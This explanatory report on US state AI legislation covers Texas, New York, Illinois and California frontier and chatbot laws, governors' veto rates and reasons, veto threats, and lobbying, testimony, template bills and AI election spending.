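Texas's AI law, HB 149, omits the broad private-sector duties proposed in an earlier bill. In December 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709, which resembled Colorado's act. It would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. In March 2025 he filed the much narrower HB 149, which became law.

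HB 149 bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, violate constitutional rights, or produce child sexual abuse material. Government agencies face additional rules, including a ban on social scoring and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

HB 149 differs from Colorado's original law largely because it requires intent. Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects far more Black applicants than white ones, though nobody designed it to. Colorado's 2024 act would have required the landlord to look for that effect and reduce it. Under HB 149, the difference in outcomes alone wouldn't prove a violation.

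The Texas law also protects companies in several ways, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A company has a defence in court if it fixes a violation and follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The law presumes that a company used reasonable care if it complied with the relevant provisions, and a sandbox allows supervised testing. However, the attorney general can demand information from a company before filing a complaint, so companies have a reason to keep records even though the law no longer requires impact assessments.

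A study that follows only the successive versions of HB 149 would miss the largest cut, because it came before the bill existed.

### New York: two rounds of cuts

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is meant to prevent disasters, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, so it regulates a handful of large developers.

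The main provisions of the bill introduced in March 2025 would have required developers to write a safety plan, have a third party review it, report serious incidents, and not fire employees who raise concerns about risks. Legislators removed the third-party review and the employee protections before passing the bill in June, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

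Critics of the audit had questioned its cost and effectiveness. Five days after the vote, too late to affect the bill, a working group set up by California's governor published a report recommending third-party assessments. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said New York labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the section on employees. If that's right, removing it made less practical difference than it seems to.

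The version that passed still had one strong restriction. Developers could not release a model if they determined that it created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

The second round of cuts came from the governor's office. New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", a procedure that isn't written into law. The governor signs the bill as passed, and legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill containing the agreed changes. Governor Kathy Hochul has used this procedure on roughly one in seven bills. The original version may be law for a few months before the second bill passes.

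Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendments, S 8828, on 27 March 2026. The bill the legislature passed covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for a model. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) reports that the amendments instead use a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

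The safety plan and the incident reports remained after both rounds. The result is still stricter than California's SB 53 in some respects, such as allowing less time to report an incident.

### Illinois: the audit returns

Illinois enacted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It was the third state law on frontier models, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first in the country to require third-party audits of AI models.

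The rest of the Illinois law closely follows California's and New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. Where the California and New York laws differed, Illinois legislators generally chose the stronger version. They took whistleblower protection from California's law and higher penalties for repeat violations from New York's.

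The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety plans.

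The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules and its own safety plan, not whether the model is safe. The developer writes that plan within a list of topics set by the law, so a company with a weak plan could get a good report by following it carefully. The auditor must also assess internal controls and can recommend ways to improve compliance.

The developer can remove trade secrets and security information from the report before publishing it and sending it to state officials. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

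These limits may help explain why the clause survived. Large developers already had to write safety plans for California and New York, so Illinois mostly added the cost of the auditor, and developers had about 18 months to prepare. This is a guess, but it fits the general pattern that clauses survive more easily when they add only a little to an existing duty.

Other legislatures have been more cautious. Virginia's SB 384 only requires state officials to study whether independent verification would work. According to Brennen, Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but does not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits.

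### The frontier bills compared

All these frontier laws descend from California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, became law in 2025 with fewer and lighter duties. The New York column below shows the act as amended in 2026, with notes on what the amendments removed.

| Clause | California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (2025–26) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
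|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | No; cut by legislators | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No; cut by legislators | Yes |
| Liability for unsafe models | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty | No; release ban cut after passage | No new duty |
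| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

Every bill includes safety plans and incident reports, but none of the enacted laws contains the shutdown requirement or the duty of reasonable care. Critics of SB 1047 had said that a full shutdown would be technically difficult and would threaten open-source development, because a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

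Penalties also fell. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, while SB 53 allows $1 million. A large developer might treat the smaller fine as a cost of doing business, although the publicity from a lawsuit could hurt it more.

New York's amendments brought its act closer to SB 53, and Illinois built on both, so the three laws are not independent evidence of which clauses survive. If SB 53 had included an audit requirement, the other two might well have had one from the start. Colorado and Texas are better evidence that the pattern is general, because their laws concern a different kind of risk and Texas is a Republican state. Both states dropped the duty to look for discrimination in advance. Colorado kept its notices to consumers, and Texas kept disclosure mainly for government agencies.

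Eight of the laws and regulations in the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 report require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or when it played a part in a decision. Advocates disagree about whether such disclosure is worth much on its own. Consumer and labour advocates argue that people can't use their existing rights if they don't know that AI was involved. But privacy law has relied on notices for decades, and many privacy advocates complain that notices leave consumers to protect themselves.

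### Where audits and lawsuits survive

Most of the exceptions involve children or another group of identifiable victims. Examples include California's audit duty for chatbots and Colorado's civil liability for fake intimate images. Washington's chatbot law, HB 2225, allows both private lawsuits and action by the attorney general, according to the March version of Gluck and Fryc's tracker. Oregon's chatbot law does too, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

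Private lawsuits matter because an attorney general has limited staff and may have political reasons not to sue. They also expose companies to many more claims, some of them weak, so businesses tend to resist them more than fines that only the attorney general can seek.

A few liability rules apply to AI generally. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars developers in injury cases from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Like Colorado's rule on dividing fault, it settles how existing law applies and doesn't create a new kind of lawsuit. Such laws may be easier to pass than laws that create new duties, though they can affect the outcome of a case just as much.

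More exceptions are likely if chatbot bills continue to spread. *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, April 2026) reported that, by one group's count, 25 states were considering bills that would let people sue AI companies over chatbot harms, and three others had already enacted protections.

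## How often do governors veto AI bills, and why?

Governors seem to veto AI bills about as often as other bills. No tracker appears to publish a national count of AI vetoes, so any rate has to be worked out from lists of individual bills. By a rough estimate, governors vetoed 3% to 6% of the AI bills that reached them in 2025, compared with MultiState's rate of 4.4% for all state bills in 2025–26. But the vetoed bills include some of the strictest that legislatures passed, and the threat of a veto can stop a bill before it reaches the governor.

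### A minimum national count

Governors vetoed at least five AI bills in 2025. Three were from California: AB 1064 on children's chatbots, SB 7 on automated employment decisions, and SB 11 on AI imitations of people's faces and voices. The other two were Virginia's HB 2094, on high-risk AI, and Colorado's HB 25-1004, on software that landlords use to set rents.

Adding those vetoes to the year's AI laws gives the approximate number of AI bills that reached governors. MultiState counted 144 laws:

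**5 ÷ (144 + 5) = 3.4%**

The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, tracked a narrower list of nearly 600 AI bills in 45 states, 73 of which had become law by late October (Transparency Coalition, 2025). Using those 73 laws raises the veto rate to 6.4%.

The count of five vetoes is almost certainly too low. With five more, the two rates would be 6.5% and 12%. MultiState and the Transparency Coalition may not count Colorado's rent bill as an AI bill, and excluding it would lower both rates.

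The counts for 2024 and 2026 are even less complete. The best-known AI bill vetoed in 2024 was California's SB 1047, which would have regulated the most advanced AI models. In 2026, governors vetoed at least two AI bills in California and a data centre moratorium in Maine, which some trackers would not count as an AI bill.

### California's veto rate

California's governor vetoes bills of all kinds much more often than the average governor does. Gavin Newsom vetoed 931 of the 6,641 bills that reached him from 2019 to 2025, or 14% (Micheli 2025, *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*). His yearly rate ranged from 8% in 2021 to almost 17% in 2019. These rates are normal for the state, where the average over 42 years was 17.4% (Micheli 2025, *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?*).

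| Year | AI bills vetoed | AI bills presented | AI veto rate | Newsom's rate for all bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | at least 1 | at least 18 | about 6% | 15.7% |
| 2025 (AI and privacy bills) | 5 | 16 | 31% | 13.4% |
| 2026 | at least 2 | more than 20 | about 10% or less | – |

Each row for AI bills has a different source. Linklaters, a law firm, reports that Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the year he vetoed SB 1047. The 2025 figures come from Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog. For 2026, the number of AI bills sent to the governor comes from Miller (2026), *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, and the two vetoes come from Johnson (2026), *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The table omits the 2026 veto rate for all bills because these sources don't give the year's veto total. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom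 sign into law — or veto* (2026) does report that 1,160 bills of all kinds reached Newsom.

The 2025 rate looks high. If Newsom had vetoed those 16 bills at his overall rate for the year, 13.4%, the chance of five or more vetoes would have been only about 5%. But legal blogs tend to list the bills that matter most to companies, which are also the ones companies are most likely to oppose.

Timing may also matter, because many AI bills pass at the end of the session. In 2024, LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reported that Newsom was vetoing about 19% of end-of-session bills, compared with nearly 16% of all bills that year. At a 19% veto rate, chance alone would produce five or more vetoes among 16 bills about one time in six.

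The veto rate depends more on which bills are counted. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, lists six vetoed bills for 2025, not five. Newsom also vetoed SB 274, on data from licence plate readers (California State Senate, 2025). A privacy group would naturally include that bill, but an AI tracker might not. Counting only the three clear AI vetoes and the seven AI laws in the legal blog's total gives a rate of 3 out of 10, or 30%. Using Stanford HAI's broader count of 20 California laws instead gives 3 out of 23, or 13%, almost exactly Newsom's ordinary rate.

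The 2024 count would also change under a broader definition, such as MultiState's, which includes self-driving vehicles. Newsom vetoed a bill that year that would have required human safety operators in heavy driverless trucks.

Across the three rows, Newsom vetoed about eight of roughly 55 AI bills, or 15%, close to his 14% rate for all bills. One more veto would raise the AI rate by almost two percentage points, so these numbers can't show whether he treated AI bills differently.

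### Why governors vetoed the main bills

SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to Linklaters, Newsom objected that the bill ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for low-risk tasks. But he accepted in his veto message, quoted by Legal Dive, that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act.

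Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, replied that the veto left companies that build extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models but imposes lighter duties. Newsom therefore probably objected less to targeting large models than to what SB 1047 required of their developers.

SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI for decisions such as hiring and pay, and required them to tell workers in advance about automated systems. Newsom called its restrictions "overly broad" and said they would burden employers "using even the most innocuous tools", according to the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources. He also wanted to see how well new state regulations worked before adding a law.

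The sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, argued that the harm was already happening. He said employers could choose from hundreds of "bossware" products, some of which had made errors such as accidentally firing people, according to HR Dive. The dispute was therefore partly about what should happen while the state waited for evidence. Waiting avoids a badly written law, but workers can lose their jobs in the meantime.

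AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that the original version would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children, and required developers to classify their systems by potential harm.

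Newsom still found the final text too broad. His veto message warned that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of the products, according to Briefly's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. The difficulty was the word "foreseeably", because a chatbot can produce so many different replies that a company may not be able to show that a harmful one is unforeseeable. A cautious company might block all minors to avoid penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

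James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the veto "deeply disappointing" and said children needed protection from dangerous and even deadly chatbots. Newsday reported that the technology industry had warned the bill could take away AI tutors and tools that detect early signs of dyslexia. If the bill did cover tutors, its definition was too broad, but a narrower definition could have fixed that and still restricted companion chatbots.

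In Virginia, Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 in March 2025. He objected in his veto message that a rigid framework couldn't keep up with a fast-moving industry and would be especially hard on small firms without large legal departments. He also argued that existing laws dealt with discrimination, privacy and the use of data. Those laws do cover many harmful decisions once someone discovers them, but HB 2094 was meant to make companies look for problems in advance, which most anti-discrimination laws don't require.

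Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, vetoed HB 25-1004 two months later. The bill targeted software that recommends rents to competing landlords. Polis agreed that landlords shouldn't collude but noted that antitrust law already prohibits it, and he worried that the bill would also ban useful tools, such as those that help identify vacant homes. Supporters of such bills answer that landlords can keep rents high by following the same software without speaking to each other, which makes an illegal agreement hard to prove. That same year, according to EPIC, Newsom did sign AB 325, which extends California's antitrust law to algorithmic pricing.

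Maine's moratorium would have paused the construction of large data centres. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, accepted the idea of a pause but vetoed the bill in April 2026 because it had no exemption for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The dispute was over local jobs and land rather than rules for AI systems.

| Bill | Too broad or badly targeted | Burden on business or innovation | Existing rules | Too early |
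|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| California AB 1064 | Yes | – | – | – |
| California SB 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado HB 25-1004 | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Maine data centre moratorium | Yes | – | – | – |

Governors complained about the bill's scope in all six vetoes, though classifying their reasons takes some judgement. Calling a bill too broad is convenient because it lets a governor reject the bill without rejecting its aim. Industry opposition, including public campaigns for vetoes, may have mattered more than the veto messages suggest.

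A conflict with federal law wasn't a main reason for any of the six vetoes. Five came before President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, so they provide little evidence of how governors respond to it.

The table also doesn't include cost to the state budget, a common reason for vetoing other bills. In 2025, Newsom used nearly the same sentence to veto four bills by Senator Anna Caballero on tax breaks and grants, according to CalMatters. Bills that regulate companies usually cost the state less than a tax credit. Those with significant costs may also have died on California's suspense file before reaching Newsom.

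### What Newsom signed and vetoed in 2026

Most of the 2025 Californian proposals came back in some form, and Newsom signed them. The clearest case is another McNerney bill, SB 947 (the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026"), which Newsom signed on 30 September, the last possible day.

SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data used, as Tobey and colleagues explain. For example, if a warehouse's software flags a worker as too slow, the warehouse can't fire the worker on that basis alone. A manager would have to check the result, perhaps by finding out whether a broken scanner caused the delay.

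The new law concentrates on discipline and dismissal, while SB 7 also covered hiring and pay. Businesses still dislike parts of it, such as a ban on using automated systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, led the opposition and complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom made a very similar complaint about SB 7.

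The narrower scope may have been enough to change Newsom's mind. The regulations mentioned in the SB 7 veto had also had another year to work, though that is a short time to assess them. Newsom may also have had a political motive, since union leaders had said that his decisions on nine AI-related bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign. Johnson reports that he signed seven of the nine, after vetoing several union-backed AI bills the year before. Any of these three reasons could explain why he signed, so the signature can't show which mattered most.

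In 2024, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation and a former state legislator, complained that Governor Newsom's "favorite word is 'innovation'", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Two years later, she said he was "catching up" with public opinion on AI.

The two vetoed union bills would have protected health care workers, but Newsom signed other limits on AI in medicine. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes one measure that protects the professional judgement of doctors and other licensed providers when they use AI, and another that requires developers of clinical tools to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. Gonzalez said there was still work to do on regulating AI in health care and requiring human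 oversight.

Other bills signed that day require employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, ban workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms, and stop lawyers from handing core legal work to AI. Another updates likeness and impersonation law to address deepfakes, which were also the subject of the vetoed SB 11.

Three weeks earlier, Newsom had signed several bills on children's safety, including SB 1119, the chatbot law that requires independent audits. According to DLA Piper (2025), he had promised in his veto message for AB 1064 to work with legislators in 2026 on a bill that would build on SB 243, the milder chatbot law he signed in 2025. SB 1119 fits that description. It doesn't contain AB 1064's broad restriction on access, but WilmerHale notes that it lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parent, sue the company. It was the only bill in the firm's review that created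 a new private right to sue.

So the veto of AB 1064 delayed regulation by a year but didn't simply weaken it. On 22 October 2025, nine days after the veto, supporters submitted a ballot initiative based largely on the bill, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement*. California's governor can't veto an initiative that voters approve. The prospect of a public vote may have encouraged Newsom and the legislature to agree on their own bill.

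Newsom's few known AI vetoes in 2026 may be the result of legislators writing bills he was more likely to accept, even if he was no more willing to regulate than before. Legislators had two years of veto messages to learn from, and Miller describes the bills they sent as restrictions on particular sectors rather than an attempt to regulate AI broadly.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a smaller list of bills. Newsom vetoed only one of the privacy, AI and advertising bills it covers, AB 1542, on sensitive personal information. The two union-backed health bills must be missing from that list, so it doesn't show that Newsom signed every AI bill.

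### Veto threats

A governor can also stop a bill by threatening to veto it. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The state Senate passed it that April. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like the leaders of both chambers, opposed it and made clear he would probably veto it. House leaders never called a vote, and the bill died when the session ended in May. SB 2 never reached Lamont, so it counts as neither a veto nor a bill presented to him.

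Leaders have good reasons to drop a bill in this position. Debating a doomed bill takes time that other bills need at the end of a session, and members have to vote on a controversial question for nothing. Members of the governor's party may also want to avoid a public dispute.

Threats like this can make a veto rate misleading. Suppose a legislature is ready to pass 40 AI bills and the governor would veto ten of them. If the governor says nothing in advance, the veto rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. If the governor warns legislative leaders about six of the ten and they drop those bills, the governor receives 34 bills and vetoes four. The rate falls to 12%, although the governor has blocked the same ten bills.

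Veto threats can also change a bill without killing it. In Connecticut, Governor Lamont opposed the 2024 bill, and a much weaker version, SB 2, followed in 2025. SB 5 of 2026 leaves out the original duties on high-risk systems. A count of vetoes would not include any of these three bills.

New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's 2024 AI act count as signed bills, even though the governors helped remove important parts of them.

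Governors have influence partly because legislators need their approval for other bills. LAist observed in 2024 that Newsom's power to sign or veto pending bills could help him in a special session on petrol prices. A sponsor with ten bills on the governor's desk has a reason to compromise on the one about AI. Nobody can measure how often this happens, because such bargains are mostly private and legislators may drop a proposal just because they guess the governor would oppose it.

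### Overrides and second vetoes

Legislatures overrode none of the vetoes described here. In California, an override takes 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. Democrats hold enough seats to do this without Republican votes, but the legislature hasn't overridden a veto since around 1980. Legislators may not want to challenge a governor of their own party, especially one who can still veto their other bills.

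In Virginia, Democrats had too few votes to override Youngkin's veto of HB 2094. In 2025 they held 51 of the 100 seats in the House of Delegates and 21 of the 40 in the Senate, far short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber. An override required substantial Republican support, which it had no realistic chance of getting.

Trying again is therefore usually a better strategy than seeking an override, but it doesn't always work. In 2025, Newsom vetoed six bills on various subjects for a second time, according to CalMatters. He had also vetoed the driverless truck bill in 2024, a year after vetoing a similar one. No successor to HB 2094 seems to have become law either.

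## What does lobbying do to AI bills?

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington grew by nearly 170% between 2022 and 2025, and most of them work for businesses. In some cases, such as Colorado's AI act, the duties that technology companies lobbied against are no longer in the law. It's much harder to say how often lobbying causes a bill to fail, because Congress enacted very few AI bills even before lobbying surged, and the industry has lost some of its biggest fights.

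### How many lobbyists work on AI?

For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They work for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules.

| Year | Federal lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
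| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025. Some of the growth may be relabelling, since a lobbyist who worked on software or privacy in 2021 may now write "AI" on the same form.

Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of them, led by the US Chamber of Commerce with 91 lobbyists, Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the other 18%. Their 1,094 pairings were about two-thirds of the 2022 total for all clients, so their lobbying has grown quickly too.

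The corporate clients that make up the 82% don't all want the same legislation. Software and services firms account for less than a third of AI lobbying, and the other corporate clients include hospitals, retailers, arms makers and media companies such as News Corp and Netflix. A publisher may well want AI developers to disclose the copyrighted material they train on, as California's AB 412 would have required, while the developers would rather not.

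### How much do they spend?

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. The two counts are inconsistent, because a 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the "record" at the end of that year. The later count probably uses a broader definition, so comparing $37 million with $53 million would exaggerate the growth.

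Companies also report their total lobbying spending, which covers every issue they lobby on. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled and Anthropic's had nearly tripled. Older technology companies still spend more. Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million in the same six months, and Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the first-quarter total for 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

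In the third quarter of 2026, the latest with figures for AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO's totals seem to run higher than others. They imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. According to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million between them that quarter, and Nvidia spent less than Anthropic. The 61% rise is therefore safer to use than the dollar total.

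There seems to be no comparable total for the states, even though they enact most AI laws. California makes organisations list the bills they lobbied on each quarter, but they report their spending only as a total. Colorado's lobbyists must also disclose whether a client supports, opposes or is only monitoring a bill. Those positions would probably be more useful for research on AI bills than another spending total.

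### Why can't anyone price the lobbying on one bill?

Federal disclosures, like California's, don't show how much a company spent on each bill. A company that reports $1 million for a quarter and lists four bills may have spent $900,000 fighting one of them, or $250,000 on each. Some of the money may also have gone to lobbying federal agencies about contracts or regulations rather than any bill.

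Descriptions of lobbying work can also be vague. One of Nvidia's lobbying firms described its work as "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss that phrase. Nvidia had an obvious interest in lawmakers' decision to drop limits on selling AI chips to China from the 2026 defence authorisation, but the disclosure can't show whether its lobbyists brought that decision about.

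The lists of bills are still useful for seeing which ones attract lobbying. In *Which bills are lobbied?*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020) trained models to identify lobbied bills from their text alone, using about 54,000 federal bills with recorded lobbying and 48,500 without. The best models were right 78% of the time, compared with 53% for guessing "lobbied" every time. Accuracy rose to 88% when the lobbied group included only bills that organisations had lobbied on at least 50 times.

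The subjects of the bills could explain much of the study's result, although its premise was that lobbying changes the text of bills in recognisable ways. Two-thirds of the bills on science, technology and communications had recorded lobbying, compared with a tenth of commemorative bills. A model could therefore score well by distinguishing telecoms bills from commemorative ones, even if lobbyists had changed neither.

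### Who testifies in Congress?

Lobbyists can also get their client's view on the record by arranging testimony at a committee hearing. Stanford HAI classified witnesses at congressional AI hearings by sector.

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–19) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–21) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
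| 117th (2021–23) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–25) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group in 2025, though the mixed "other" category is slightly larger. The starting share is based on few people, since only five witnesses appeared in 2017, compared with 102 in 2025.

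Civil society's share grew along with industry's, while the shares of government officials and academics fell. These declines matter because companies now build most of the leading models and know the most about them. When a company testifies that a safety test is unworkable, legislators need someone without a commercial stake who understands the technology well enough to disagree, and academics are the obvious candidates.

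A group's share of witnesses measures how often it was invited to testify, not how much influence it had. Committee leaders choose most witnesses, so a chair who already opposes regulation may invite companies that agree. Their testimony then reflects the chair's view rather than changing it.

### Who writes the bills?

Some organisations write model bills, which are templates that legislators anywhere can adapt. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared three templates with 1,804 state and federal AI bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. One template reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group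 of state legislators and businesses.

The researchers split every text into sentences and scored how closely each sentence of a template matched wording in a bill, based on the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" if at least ten template sentences of ten or more words scored 80% or higher.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | To April 2025 | Total |
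|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills (1.4%) closely matched a template, and the civil rights group's template had more matches than the company's. Five of the civil rights group's 12 matches were in Congress. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, follows the template almost sentence by sentence but omits its section on data security. The ACLU, which made the comparison, endorsed that bill, so it isn't a neutral party, but others can easily repeat its method.

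The true amount of borrowing is probably higher. The comparison covers only three templates, and a bill that copies one crucial definition would fall far short of the ten-sentence threshold. Connecticut's SB 2 also fell below the threshold, although an earlier investigation by the news site The Record had linked it to Workday's template. The researchers also trimmed the 245 longest bills to the passages around AI keywords, which could have removed some matching text.

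Matching text also doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee released its template in December 2023, yet four bills from that year resemble it. Unless legislators introduced all four in the last few weeks of the year, the Committee must have borrowed from earlier bills or drawn on the same source.

Matches with Workday's template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and a campaign against the template may have contributed to the drop. If so, a template can become less useful to its author once legislators know where it came from.

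A company can also write its own bill for Congress, as Anthropic did with the draft federal AI bill it circulated in 2026. Researchers can compare such a draft with later bills only if the text becomes public.

### Lobbying by unions and advocacy groups

Businesses sometimes lose even when they campaign hard. In 2026 Governor Newsom signed California's SB 947, a bill on automated firing, over CalChamber's opposition. He also signed most of the AI bills on the unions' list. Supporters of AB 1064, a bill on children's chatbots, got a different law a year after that bill was vetoed.

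The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause is the clearest match in Congress between a public request and later bill text. Public Knowledge and LawAI had both wanted a narrower clause, but the sponsors may have needed one to win votes anyway, so even this match doesn't prove that the advocates caused the change.

These examples come from bills that drew a lot of press coverage. Companies may lobby more successfully on bills that few people outside the committee follow.

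### What did election money buy?

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the two networks of political committees that led AI spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors. Public First formed months later to oppose it and says it supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections.

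AI companies, executives and investors on both sides gave more than $180 million to such groups before the election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Spending on congressional races was much lower. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. (Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.) The rest of the $180 million may have gone to nonprofits or state races, or remained unspent.

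The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The act was already law when Bores lost in June, so the money could only affect later bills, mainly by making other legislators afraid to sponsor them. Within weeks of his defeat, however, the governor of Illinois signed a frontier AI law that was stricter than New York's.

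After the primaries, the networks mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation.

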